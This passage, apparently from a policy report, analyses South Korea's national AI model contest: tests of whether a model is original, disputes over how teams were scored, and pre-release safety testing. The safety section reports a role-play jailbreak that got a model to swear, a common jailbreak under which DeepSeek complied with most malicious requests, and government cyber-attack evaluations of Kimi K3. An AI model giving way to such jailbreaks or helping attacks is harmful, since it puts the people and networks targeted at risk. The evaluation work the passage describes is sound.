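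The Pearson correlation removes that average first. Subtracting 1 from every weight leaves −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 for model A, and −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for model B. The products are now 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, which add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. Knowing which of A's weights are above average therefore doesn't help predict which of B's are.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later published a corrected analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which applied both measures to real models. These included INTELLECT-3, which another developer had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE. The last row of the table adds the reported figures for Naver Cloud's encoder.

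| Pair | Weights compared | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | LayerNorm | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | LayerNorm | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | LayerNorm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naver Cloud's and Alibaba's encoders | Vision encoder | 0.995 | 0.99 |

Solar Open was at least as similar to Microsoft's model as to GLM, the model it had supposedly copied. Each layer has 4,096 of these weights, and the correlation between two unrelated lists of that length typically varies around zero by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A correlation of 0.01 or 0.02 in a single layer is therefore about what chance would produce. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM, in case Upstage had reordered the layers, and found no match.

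Sionic AI warns that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle whether one model derives from another. A team could copy a model and replace only these weights, so a correlation near zero in one small set of weights doesn't rule out copying. A correlation near 1 across many large sets of weights, however, would be very hard to explain without copying.

### Checking the training record

Logs and checkpoints are better evidence because they cover a model's whole history. The ministry's expert evaluators examined log files as well as technical reports. During the Upstage dispute, the ministry said it would accept a model as built from scratch if its weights started out random and its logs and checkpoints had all been verified.

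The start of the log is especially useful for checking whether a model was trained from scratch. An untrained model with 196,000 possible tokens gives each about the same probability, so its first pretraining penalty should be about −ln(1/196,000), or 12.2. A model that started from trained weights would usually begin far lower. A developer could hide this by replacing the tokenizer, which would push the first penalty back up, but the penalty would then fall suspiciously fast.

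Someone could invent a training log, since it is only a list of numbers. An auditor should therefore load several checkpoints, measure their loss on the recorded data and check that the results match the log. The weights should also change gradually from one checkpoint to the next, and a sudden jump might mean that someone swapped in other weights.

Evaluators can also compare the claimed training run with the computing cluster's usage records. Solar Open 2 uses about 15 billion parameters for each token and trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 6 × 15 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. At 40% utilisation, 768 B200s would need about 15 days. If the records showed only two days of heavy work, the claimed run could not have taken place on that cluster. The South Korean government is well placed to make this check because it pays for many of the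 teams' GPUs.

The strongest test is to repeat part of the training. The team gives the auditor a checkpoint, the data that came next and all the settings, and the auditor continues the run to see whether it reaches the next checkpoint. The results won't match exactly, because chips add numbers in slightly different orders. The auditor should therefore run the same segment twice and use the difference between the two results as the tolerance. Repeating a thousandth of a 15-day run would take the same cluster about 22 minutes.

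Auditors should always rerun the first segment, since it shows whether the model began with fresh weights. It would be better to choose the other segments by comparing all neighbouring checkpoints, which takes little compute, and rerunning those with the largest changes than to choose them at random. If a team swapped in foreign weights once in a run of 1,000 segments, ten random reruns would have only a 1% chance of including the right one.

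### Tests that need only the finished model

Researchers have developed tests for cases where an auditor has no training record, or has one but doesn't trust it. Most of these tests address a narrower question than the ministry's. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by further processing a base model, for example through extra training or by storing the weights less precisely. A model with its own language core and a borrowed encoder doesn't fit neatly into either the derived or the independent category.

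With access to both models' weights, an auditor can look for patterns that survive later changes. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) uses the products of weight matrices in each layer. Reordering a layer's internal neurons would defeat a number-by-number comparison of the weights, but it doesn't change these products. In the paper's tests, the resulting score separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned (trimmed) and compressed descendants from independently trained models and from distilled models, which behave like the original but don't contain its weights. This suits the South Korean rules, which forbid using another model's weights but don't mention training on its outputs. According to the paper, a score doesn't prove a model's origin by itself, and people should also check release records.

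An auditor who can only send questions to a model has to compare its behaviour with that of other models. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), one such test on 176 models correctly identified 146 of 160 derived pairs, missing about 9%, and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, or about 0.04%.

Even at that rate, if officials in a national contest compared five entries with 50 foreign models each, the 250 comparisons would carry about a 10% chance of at least one false accusation (1 − (2,399/2,400)<sup>250</sup>), assuming the errors are independent. The rate is also imprecise because it is based on a single error. The true rate could plausibly be five times higher, which would raise the chance to about 40%. Officials should therefore respond to a positive result by inspecting the logs and weights rather than eliminating the team.

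Other methods try to limit false accusations in advance. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) produces a list of possible ancestors instead of a verdict on each pair. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) had already offered provable control over false positives, although the 2026 paper criticises earlier methods for lacking provable control over errors. The 2025 method relies on the fact that models remember later training examples better than earlier ones. If a suspect model's behaviour matches the shuffled order of another developer's training data, the match is unlikely to be due to chance.

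The ministry would find it hard to use this last method to test whether a model was derived from a foreign one, because the foreign developer, such as Alibaba or Zhipu, would have to provide the order of its training data. It could instead apply the method to a Korean team's own data. A match would support the team's claim to have trained on that data in that order, but it wouldn't show that the team started from random weights.

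All of these error rates are probably lower than they would be in practice, because few of the tested models came from people trying to hide something. *Stemma* (2026), which needs only text replies from the suspect model, states that it assumes nobody has adapted the model to avoid detection. A team competing for public money would have a reason to adapt its model that way. A text-only test would also probably have cleared Naver Cloud, whose language model was its own.

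### Does originality make the supply safer?

Requiring strict originality does little to keep today's service running, because nobody can take back an open-weight encoder already stored on Korean machines. Standard permissive licences protect existing copies, although some critics of Naver Cloud argued that Alibaba could withdraw the licence. Ryu saw no licensing problem. The labour ministry's benefits assistant answers written questions, so it wouldn't use the vision encoder.

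The argument about free-riding is better because it concerns the ability to build future models. If foreign developers stopped releasing weights, a team that had only adapted other people's models could maintain its last one but might not be able to build a better one. This is a good reason for a national programme to require its teams to pretrain a language model themselves.

Naver Cloud had pretrained 32B Think itself, using 6 trillion tokens in the first of four stages alone. When the government eliminated Naver Cloud for using borrowed encoders, it lost a team with the skill it most wanted to develop. It could have allowed borrowed encoders in the first round and required the team to replace them by the second.

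Naver later showed that this would have been feasible. In June, five months after the ruling, its *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) described a new 637-million-parameter vision encoder, trained from random weights on Korean and English images and text. Naver had also trained its own audio encoder on roughly 1,000 hours of speech. A 4-billion-parameter model using both encoders beat the older 8B Omni on every benchmark in Naver's comparison. Better training methods probably explain some of the gain, but replacing the foreign encoders evidently didn't seriously harm performance.

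Naver can argue that its dependence on the encoder was never very deep, because it said in January that it could replace the encoder and later did so. The ministry can reply that until then Naver had only promised a replacement, and that the ruling may have prompted it to act. Naver now argues that the armed forces can confidently adopt a model only if the developer built it on its own technology.

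Defence also provides the best security argument for strict originality. Someone could train an encoder to misread a particular vehicle marking, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal it. Further training might not remove the flaw, but starting again from random weights would. Even then, a team that trains on foreign data or another model's answers could introduce a similar flaw. Officials therefore have good reason to demand domestic weights and a record of the training data for a military vision system.

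For most other uses, the time needed to replace a component is a better measure of risk than where it was made. A team could list each borrowed part and show how long it would take to replace, preferably by having already built a small version of the replacement. A borrowed encoder that the team can replace in five months is a modest risk, since the old one keeps working in the meantime. A borrowed language model is a much larger risk, because replacing it means repeating most of the project.

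## Scoring the competing teams

A team whose model counts as domestic must still compete with the other teams. South Korea's science ministry has ranked the teams in the Foundation Model Project twice, each time dividing 100 points between benchmark results, expert assessments and user assessments. In August 2026 fewer than five points separated the four remaining teams, and the ministry eliminated the one with the best benchmark score. The published scores are detailed enough for readers to work out why that team was eliminated and which other rules would have changed the result.

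### The first round

In January 2026, benchmarks were worth 40 points, which Digital Today breaks down into three parts. Tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, were worth 10 points and covered maths, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety. Thirteen well-known international benchmarks, the same for every team, were worth 20. The last 10 came from five benchmarks that compared each model with the foreign model its developer had set out to match.

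Ten outside experts read the technical reports and training logs and awarded up to 35 points for the technology, the results and each team's plans. The other 25 points came from 49 professional users of AI, including heads of start-ups, who tried websites built on the models and judged their usefulness and running costs.

LG AI Research came first or tied for first on every part. It earned 33.6 points for benchmarks, 31.6 from the experts and the full 25 from the users, or 90.2 in total. The ministry probably scaled the user scores to give the best team 25, because all 49 users are very unlikely to have given full marks.

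NC AI was eliminated because it had the lowest total score, and the ministry removed Naver Cloud because it had used borrowed encoders. Motif Technologies joined in February through the extra call for applicants, six months after the original teams had started.

The panel that chose Motif later drew criticism for its overlap with earlier panels. Five of its eight members had served on earlier panels for the project, and three of them had taken part in the January evaluation, according to *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* (최, 2026). The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which administers the contest, has 7,521 registered assessors, yet 320 of them did 38% of its assessments over five years. Naver Cloud and NC AI were free to reapply, and they could reasonably have wanted a panel without anyone who had just evaluated them. The overlap doesn't prove bias, though, and judges who know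 the earlier entries can apply a consistent standard. NIPA's head promised to look at the problem again.

### The second round

The ministry kept the 40-35-25 split in August but changed what was inside it.

| Category | First round, January 2026 | Second round, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 points: 10 NIA, 20 common international tests, 10 tests against each team's target model | 40 points: 25 AAII, 15 NIA |
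| Experts | 35 points, ten people | 35 points, ten people |
| Users | 25 points, 49 professional users | 25 points: 15 from 49 professional users, 10 from 185 members of the public |

The AAII, the private index of general ability in English, replaced the international tests. NIA's tests covered Korean, suitability for local use, safety and reliability, according to Asia Business Daily (2026). The ministry raised usability from 10 to 15 of the experts' 35 points. Three of the experts came from industry, five from universities and two from research institutes.

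The public panel was new. About 1,400 people applied, and officials drew 200 at random. They checked each person's employer and asked for a pledge about conflicts of interest, as 안 reports. Some dropped out because of a conflict and others never submitted marks, which left 185. Officials also filtered out block votes, such as full marks for one company and the lowest marks for another.

*과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) reported the scores in the next table when the ministry finally released them.

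| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |
| Highest minus lowest | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

LG's total fell by 21 points between the rounds, but the drop is weak evidence about its model's quality because both the tests and how results were converted into points had changed.

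### How 25 points outweighed 35

A category affects the ranking only if its scores differ between teams. If the experts had given every team 30 out of 35, they would have had no influence on the result, despite controlling more than a third of the points. In August they came fairly close to this, with only 2.4 points between their highest and lowest scores. The users had ten fewer points to award, but their highest and lowest scores were 5.0 points apart. Relative to the points available, the users' range was nearly three times the experts'.

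Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, the lowest-scoring team to survive. It scored 4.0 points more than LG on the benchmarks, but 2.4 fewer with the experts and 4.8 fewer with the users. Without the user category, Motif would have come second with 51.7 points out of 75, just behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated with 50.1.

Motif would not have come last without the two panels in the user category, although Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters that it was hard to call any category decisive. He was right that the public panel didn't change the outcome, since Motif would still have come last without that panel's 10 points. Removing only the professional users' scores would also have left Motif last, though by only 0.3 points.

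Other weights can be tried on the same results by dividing each team's score by the category's maximum and multiplying by a new weight.

| Benchmarks / experts / users | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 35 / 25 (actual) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 75.1 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 65.8 | Motif |
| One third each | 71.9 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 65.1 | Motif |
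| 50 / 30 / 20 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | Motif |
| 60 / 25 / 15 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 63.3 | 64.7 | LG |

If the weights for expert and user scores stay in a 35:25 ratio, Motif overtakes LG only when benchmarks count for more than about 55% of the total. A small change in the weights therefore wouldn't have prevented Motif's elimination. A government that wanted the strongest model on general tests would have needed a quite different contest.

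The order of the three remaining teams is more sensitive to the weights. LG overtakes Upstage if benchmarks count for less than about 28% of the total score and the other categories keep the same ratio to each other. The third round will keep only two of these teams, and the ministry is discussing the rules with all three, so each can work out which weights would suit it.

The users' influence also depended on Motif's inclusion. Among the other three teams, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 2.1 points for benchmarks, 1.0 for users and 0.4 for experts. If the ministry used the same scheme and weights again for these three teams and they performed similarly, benchmarks would matter most.

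### Motif's objection

Motif at first accepted the decision, but nine days later it publicly contested the result, having filed an objection on 25 August. *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) suggests that the company was concerned about its business after the contest, since an official verdict of poor usability could put off customers.

The ministry had released little that Motif could use to judge the decision. On 18 August it published category averages and gaps, but no team's scores. Ryu said the differences were too small to justify naming category winners, and that doing so could harm companies. After complaints about transparency, the ministry named the winners two days later (김, 2026, *독자 AI 프로젝트 평가 투명성 논란에 과기정통부 항목별 1위 공개*). Motif then asked for every team's scores, the method for converting benchmark results and the criteria for experts and users. The other teams agreed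 to disclosure, and the ministry published the table of scores on the evening of 27 August.

Motif mainly objected to how AAII scores were converted into contest points. *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까* (이, 2026) explains that Motif scored 47 on the index, 16 points above LG's 31, but led by about four points in the contest. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University defended the ministry in a column, *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026). He argued that compressing the gap was a sensible correction because nobody can say exactly what a gap on the index means.

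The ministry seems to have simply multiplied every index score by 25/100. Motif's exact index score was 47.4, a quarter of which is 11.85, and its contest score for the AAII was 11.9. SK Telecom scored 35 on the index, a quarter of which is 8.75, and received 8.8. A 16-point gap on the index therefore becomes a four-point gap in the contest, but the scores stay in the same proportion to each other.

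Under this conversion, even the best model in the world, which scored 63 on the index in August, would have earned only 15.8 of the 25 points. No team could realistically have earned the other nine. On NIA's tests, all four teams earned between 12.7 and 13.4 of the 15 points. Motif came last on those too, but by too little to matter much.

The next table changes only the index score that earns full marks. The ministry didn't publish Upstage's and LG's AAII points separately, so their totals assume the same conversion and may be slightly off.

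| Index score that earns all 25 points | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (apparently used) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| 63, the world's best model | 75.7 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 72.6 | Motif |
| 47, the best entrant | 80.4 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 78.9 | LG |

Motif was therefore right to ask about the conversion, because one defensible version would have kept it in the contest. The ministry probably also scaled the user scores to the best entrant in January. But this method makes each team's points depend on who else is competing. If Motif had withdrawn and Upstage's 37 had become the top score, Upstage would have moved narrowly ahead of SK Telecom, even though neither model had changed. Officials can avoid this by fixing both ends of the scale before they see any results.

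The objection was weaker as a reason to reverse the decision. The teams had seen the final scheme in advance and, according to the ministry, had not objected. A company that accepts a scoring rule can't reasonably demand a new one because it lost, unless the ministry hid part of the rule or broke it. Officials said they would mainly check whether the procedure and its form were unfair, which left little room to ask whether the scale itself was sensible.

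NIPA told Motif on 10 September that it had dismissed the objection. Motif had attached a six-page statement but received only the result (이데일리, *6장 입장문 냈는데…독파모 이의제기에 돌아온 정부 답변은 ‘기각’ 한줄*, 2026). The ministry said it would explain its reasoning to the company separately (김, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*, 2026). Motif had already ruled out returning for the third round whatever the answer, so a written explanation would have had very little downside for the ministry. It would also have shown the three remaining teams how the ministry interprets its rules.

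Ahn Kwang-seop, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, thinks there would have been a row whichever team had lost. In *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것* (안, 2026), he blames the ministry for never settling what kind of project this was. The scores support his criticism. Motif should have stayed if the ministry wanted the team best able to build a strong general model, but dropping it was easier to justify if the ministry wanted a model that people could use soon. The 100-point score combined both aims, and nobody had said which took priority when they conflicted.

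### Did anyone tune a model to the test?

Some also suspected that Motif's lead wasn't entirely real. Tuning a model to a known test is called benchmark overfitting, or "benchmaxxing" in the Korean debate. In July AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, reportedly approached teams in the contest and told them its data and methods could raise their scores on particular benchmarks, according to 서. Some people in the industry then suspected one team of raising its AAII score by working only on the items where it scored worst.

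Lee Seung-hyun writes that Motif had bought a dataset related to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII). Motif said it hadn't done any separate training to raise its score, and nobody has established that it cheated. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and left the scores unchanged because Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

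That finding is useful but limited, because Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers to its questions. An industry source pointed out that it doesn't see which data the developer used or how. A tester can still look for memorisation by rewriting the questions. Suppose a model gets 80% on 500 published questions and 70% on 500 new ones of equal difficulty. The standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so a ten-point drop would be strong evidence that the model had seen the published questions.

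Targeted practice is harder to detect. A team could buy thousands of tasks that resemble one of the index's tests without copying any of them. The model would learn to do that type of task, so it would also do well on new ones, and its answers would look like those of a model with good general training. The difference would show up only in other kinds of work, where a poor result could have many causes.

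To tell whether a higher benchmark score reflects greater capability or tuning to the benchmark, an auditor would need the list of training datasets and copies of the model from before and after training on each one. If a dataset raises the benchmark score by 20 points and the score on a hidden test of related skills by 18, the model has become more capable. If the hidden score rises by only three, most of the gain is tuning. The ministry already examines training logs to check independence, so it could ask for this material without a new procedure.

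The public evidence on Motif is mixed but leans slightly in its favour. Its last place on NIA's tests fits the suspicion, but a gap of 0.7 points out of 15 is weak evidence. When Artificial Analysis changed some of its tests in the autumn, Motif 3 fell from 78% of Kimi K3's score to 76%. A model whose score depended heavily on the old tests would probably have fallen further, though many tests stayed the same.

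Whatever Motif did, the scheme gave every team a reason to try to raise its index score. Upstage's commercial model gained about seven index points from one test when it learned to use a computer's command line. A gain of that size was worth about 1.8 contest points, twice the gap between second and third place.

### Hidden tests and pass marks

The most obvious remedy is to use more tests and keep some of them secret. Ahn recommends combining benchmarks for reasoning, coding and agents, arguing that a good model does well on any of them, while reusing an old benchmark encourages developers to tune their models to it. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University wants tests that reflect South Korea's factories, language, culture and security needs, which a foreign index doesn't measure. The labour ministry could contribute old enquiries about unemployment benefit, which could be kept secret and would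 reflect local needs.

Secret questions can leak, and outsiders can't check whether they are any good, but both problems are manageable. Suppose NIA writes 2,000 questions and draws 300 at random for each round, and a team has obtained 200 of the 2,000. The team would know about 30 of the 300, so a model that would otherwise answer 60% correctly would get about 64%. If the test were worth 15 points, the leak would add 0.6 points, which is less than the gap between second and third place in the last round. The agency could publish the 300 questions after each round so that outsiders could criticise them.

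Lee Seung-hyun would use the AAII either as a pass mark or with a weight of 20 to 30%. The second option would change nothing, since the index counted for 25% in August, as he acknowledges. A pass mark would reduce the incentive to chase index points, because a team would gain nothing by exceeding it, but the mark would be difficult to set. A mark of 30 would have let all four teams through in August, 36 would have eliminated SK Telecom and LG, and 40 would have left only Motif. Updates to the index also shift scores, so a team near the mark could pass or fail because the scoring changed.

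A pass mark suits the ministry's goal of getting adequate models for public services. It is much less suitable for the ministry's other goal, coming close to the best models abroad, because a model that barely passes counts the same as one that is far better.

Some of the surviving teams also want benchmarks to count for less. An employee of one said that even a fairly small model can raise its score by concentrating on a particular benchmark. This is true, but the employee's team has a stake in the scoring. On the August results, a lower benchmark weight would help LG and hurt Upstage, and the ministry should set the weight without giving either of them a veto.

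### Measuring usefulness

The ministry could also keep its emphasis on usability and measure it better. Lee Seung-hyun supports this but concedes that written assessments by ten people are a weak basis for 35 points and hard to reproduce. If experts' marks for the same team typically differ by three points, the average of ten marks has a standard error of about 0.9 (3 / √10). Some of this error cancels out because the same experts mark every team, but the 0.4 points between the three survivors is still too small a gap to show which of them the experts would prefer on another day.

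In 서's round-up of proposals, Lee suggests measuring how quickly a model replies, what it costs to run, how well it works with other software, and how it performs in trials by companies and public bodies. Speed and cost are easy to measure if all teams use the same chips and tasks. Officials should record the slowest replies as well as the average, because a benefits assistant that usually answers in three seconds but sometimes takes two minutes will lose users.

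The model with the lowest price per answer may cost more once corrections are included. Suppose one model charges the labour ministry 20 won per answer and is right 90% of the time, while another charges 60 won and is right 95% of the time. If each mistake takes 2,000 won worth of staff time to correct, the first model costs 220 won per enquiry (20 + 0.1 × 2,000) and the second costs 160 won. If a correction costs less than 800 won, the first model is cheaper. The scoring rule should therefore specify the cost of a mistake, which will differ between a benefits office and a hospital.

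These measures wouldn't necessarily have favoured the teams that survived. Motif 3 needs about as much arithmetic as Upstage's Solar Open 2 to produce the same text, though it needs more memory. Measuring cost and task success might have helped Motif 3 if its poor user score came partly from an unpolished website.

Park Seung-hee, vice-president of the Korean company Nara Knowledge Information, notes that users judge the interface and connected tools along with the model, so she wants evaluators to record exactly which version and system they tested. The ministry could also give each team two scores, one for its model behind a plain interface shared by all teams and one for its own product. Comparing the scores would help show whether a team's strength was in its model or in the engineering around it.

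Actual adoption would be a more direct measure, and the National Assembly Research Service has recommended looking at real use and market share. Ahn replies that South Korea lacks objective data on who uses its models, so evaluators would rely on impressions. Measuring adoption also raises a problem of fairness, because adoption reflects a company's customers and partners as well as its model. In August the experts praised SK Telecom for running its model in large commercial services and Upstage for connecting its model to the web portal Daum. Those are real achievements, but a small research company will always do badly on them, so a contest that gives them heavy weight should probably not invite such companies.

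### Hiding the developer's name

In both rounds, the users knew which company had made each model. Motif suspected that its low profile had hurt its score, and some other participants also asked for anonymous tests. The ministry had refused them since the first round because people can often identify a model by asking it questions.

This is a weak reason to show everyone the name. Organisers can instruct the models not to identify themselves, filter out replies that do, and use the same interface for all of them. They can also check whether the models stayed anonymous by asking the panel to guess which model is which. With three teams and 185 people, random guessing would produce about 62 correct answers for each model. If more than about 75 people identified a model correctly, its identity had probably leaked, and officials could take that into account.

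Nobody knows how much reputation affected the August scores. For reputation to have kept Motif behind LG, it must have accounted for more than 3.2 of the 4.8 points Motif lost to LG among users, or over two-thirds. Upstage, a better-known start-up, scored 18.1, close to LG's 18.9, so a simple preference for large companies can't explain the whole result. People may still have marked Motif down because they had never heard of it.

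The ministry could measure the effect of developers' names on the marks by showing the names to half the public panel and hiding them from the other half. If marks out of 10 typically vary by two points from person to person, a panel of 185 would be large enough to detect an effect of about 0.6 points or more. Motif trailed SK Telecom by 1.8 points with the public, so an effect large enough to explain much of that gap would be detectable. The ministry would need to count only the marks from the half that did not see the names.

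The experts can't judge the teams blind in the same way, because they read technical reports in which the teams describe their own work. They could at least score a set of unlabelled answers before reading the reports.

### What the ministry has decided for the third round

On 29 September the ministry denied that it would cancel the third round, but it had not decided how to run it. By late November the round had no final scoring rules, only the planned "moving target".

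LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and the ministry plans to finish the evaluation around mid-February, according to 김's November report. The ministry and the teams have discussed hiding company and model names from the user panel. An industry source said the talks were moving towards this, but the ministry had not confirmed the change or how it would work. It also has not announced the weights, the benchmarks or the role of the AAII.

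The ministry should publish the formula that turns each result into points along with the weights, since a change of formula alone could have saved Motif. The ministry also needs a rule for near-ties. If second and third place are again 0.9 points apart, a different set of ten experts might well reverse them. A new hidden test for those two teams would be a better way to decide who keeps about 1,000 GPUs, and officials could prepare it in advance and run it within days.

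## Testing safety and security before release

In both rounds of South Korea's contest so far, nearly all the points were for capability, usefulness and originality, and safety counted for very little. A national programme also needs to know whether its model could help an attacker or harm the people who rely on it, preferably before anyone can download it.

### Safety in the contest's scores

In January 2026 the Korea AI Safety Institute, a state research body, helped the National Information Society Agency (NIA) with the safety and reliability parts of its 10-point test, according to Digital Today. In August safety was one of seven areas in NIA's 15-point test (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

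If the seven areas counted equally, safety was worth about 2.1 of the 100 points. Motif finished 3.2 points behind the lowest-scoring survivor. Any one of the three surviving teams could therefore have lost all its safety points and still advanced.

The ministry treated independence much more strictly than safety, removing Naver Cloud in January for failing a minimum standard despite a good score. The published criteria contain no such minimum for safety. The experts could reward safety in their own marks, and Money Today reports that LG AI Research got credit for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI, but extra marks for one team don't disqualify another that neglects safety.

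A member of August's public panel got a model to swear without any filtering by asking it to help create a fictional character, according to 이 (2026), in *국가대표 AI 먼저 써 봤더니..."취지 환영, 이용 유인·안전성은 과제"*. Swearing is a minor failure, but people use the same role-playing trick to ask for much more dangerous help.

### What the AI Safety Institute can do

The institute opened in November 2024. Its *AI Safety Assessment* page lists risks that need national attention, including models that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. When 정 (2026) visited for *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, staff were testing new Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous behaviour.

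Few of the results are public. The institute tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026 but published only their names and the areas tested, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). Some in the industry suspected that the institute didn't want to expose the gap between Korean and foreign models. One exception was the result for Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, which scored higher on safety than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, as MLex reported in *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The comparison was an easy one because both foreign models dated from 2024.

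The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, now plans to publish as much as possible unless the developer refuses. That exception makes sense when a private company volunteers its model, but much less sense when taxpayers funded the model.

Kim, the director of the AI Safety Institute, said in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that the institute cannot approve or stop a release. It provides evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do. He also wants a way to test models before release, because developers don't have to give the institute access. A national programme can solve this problem easily, since the ministry can make access a condition of lending GPUs.

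### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). It sets extra duties for "high-performance" AI, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes as systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total. Their operators may have to adopt a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life. A draft notice would also require them to submit the results to the government and would add risk-based criteria to the compute threshold (Baker Botts, *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*).

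The Act's computation threshold is too high to cover models in the current contest. One team's GPUs can perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in six months at 16-bit precision, a seventh of the threshold, and Upstage's Solar Open 2 needed less than a hundredth of the threshold. The Frontier AI Project's planned chips could perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, eleven times the threshold. Lee reports that the project is due to start in March 2027, so the Act may soon apply to a state-funded model.

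*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials presented these duties as a world first. The claim is doubtful, because the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is low enough to cover a model on which a Korean team spent its whole six-month allocation.

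Compute is also a poor measure of danger. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. A model with a dangerous ability could then fall below the threshold while remaining just as dangerous. Enforcement will be gentle at first. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports that the government promised "minimum necessary regulation" and a guidance period before fines.

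### Testing for help with attacks

A government can go beyond legal requirements and test a model directly. One of the best published examples is a joint test of Kimi K3 by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. They published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before the deadline for releasing its weights.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

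| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Vulnerabilities that led to full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models, whose safeguards the testers had turned off to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small, badly defended networks. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

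The single success is still important because anyone would soon be able to download the model that achieved it. The first model to complete this attack, a preview of Claude Mythos, had done so three months earlier, in April.

Biological risk is harder to test. Experts can write questions about the laboratory steps where novices usually fail, but a model that answers them correctly might still be little help in the lab. A better test is to give two groups of novices a harmless task that needs similar skills and let only one group use the model. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 20% succeed with the model but only 10% without it. The standard error of that ten-point difference is about five points, so even a doubling of the success rate would be barely detectable. A trial large enough to be conclusive would be hard to fit into a six-month contest round, so a government should start it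 early with an unfinished version of the model.

### Testing for misuse and mistakes

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek looked at how easily people could misuse or hijack a model. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

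Officials should also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0% on the jailbreak test. Kim says the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean, so a Korean programme needs to run both tests in Korean.

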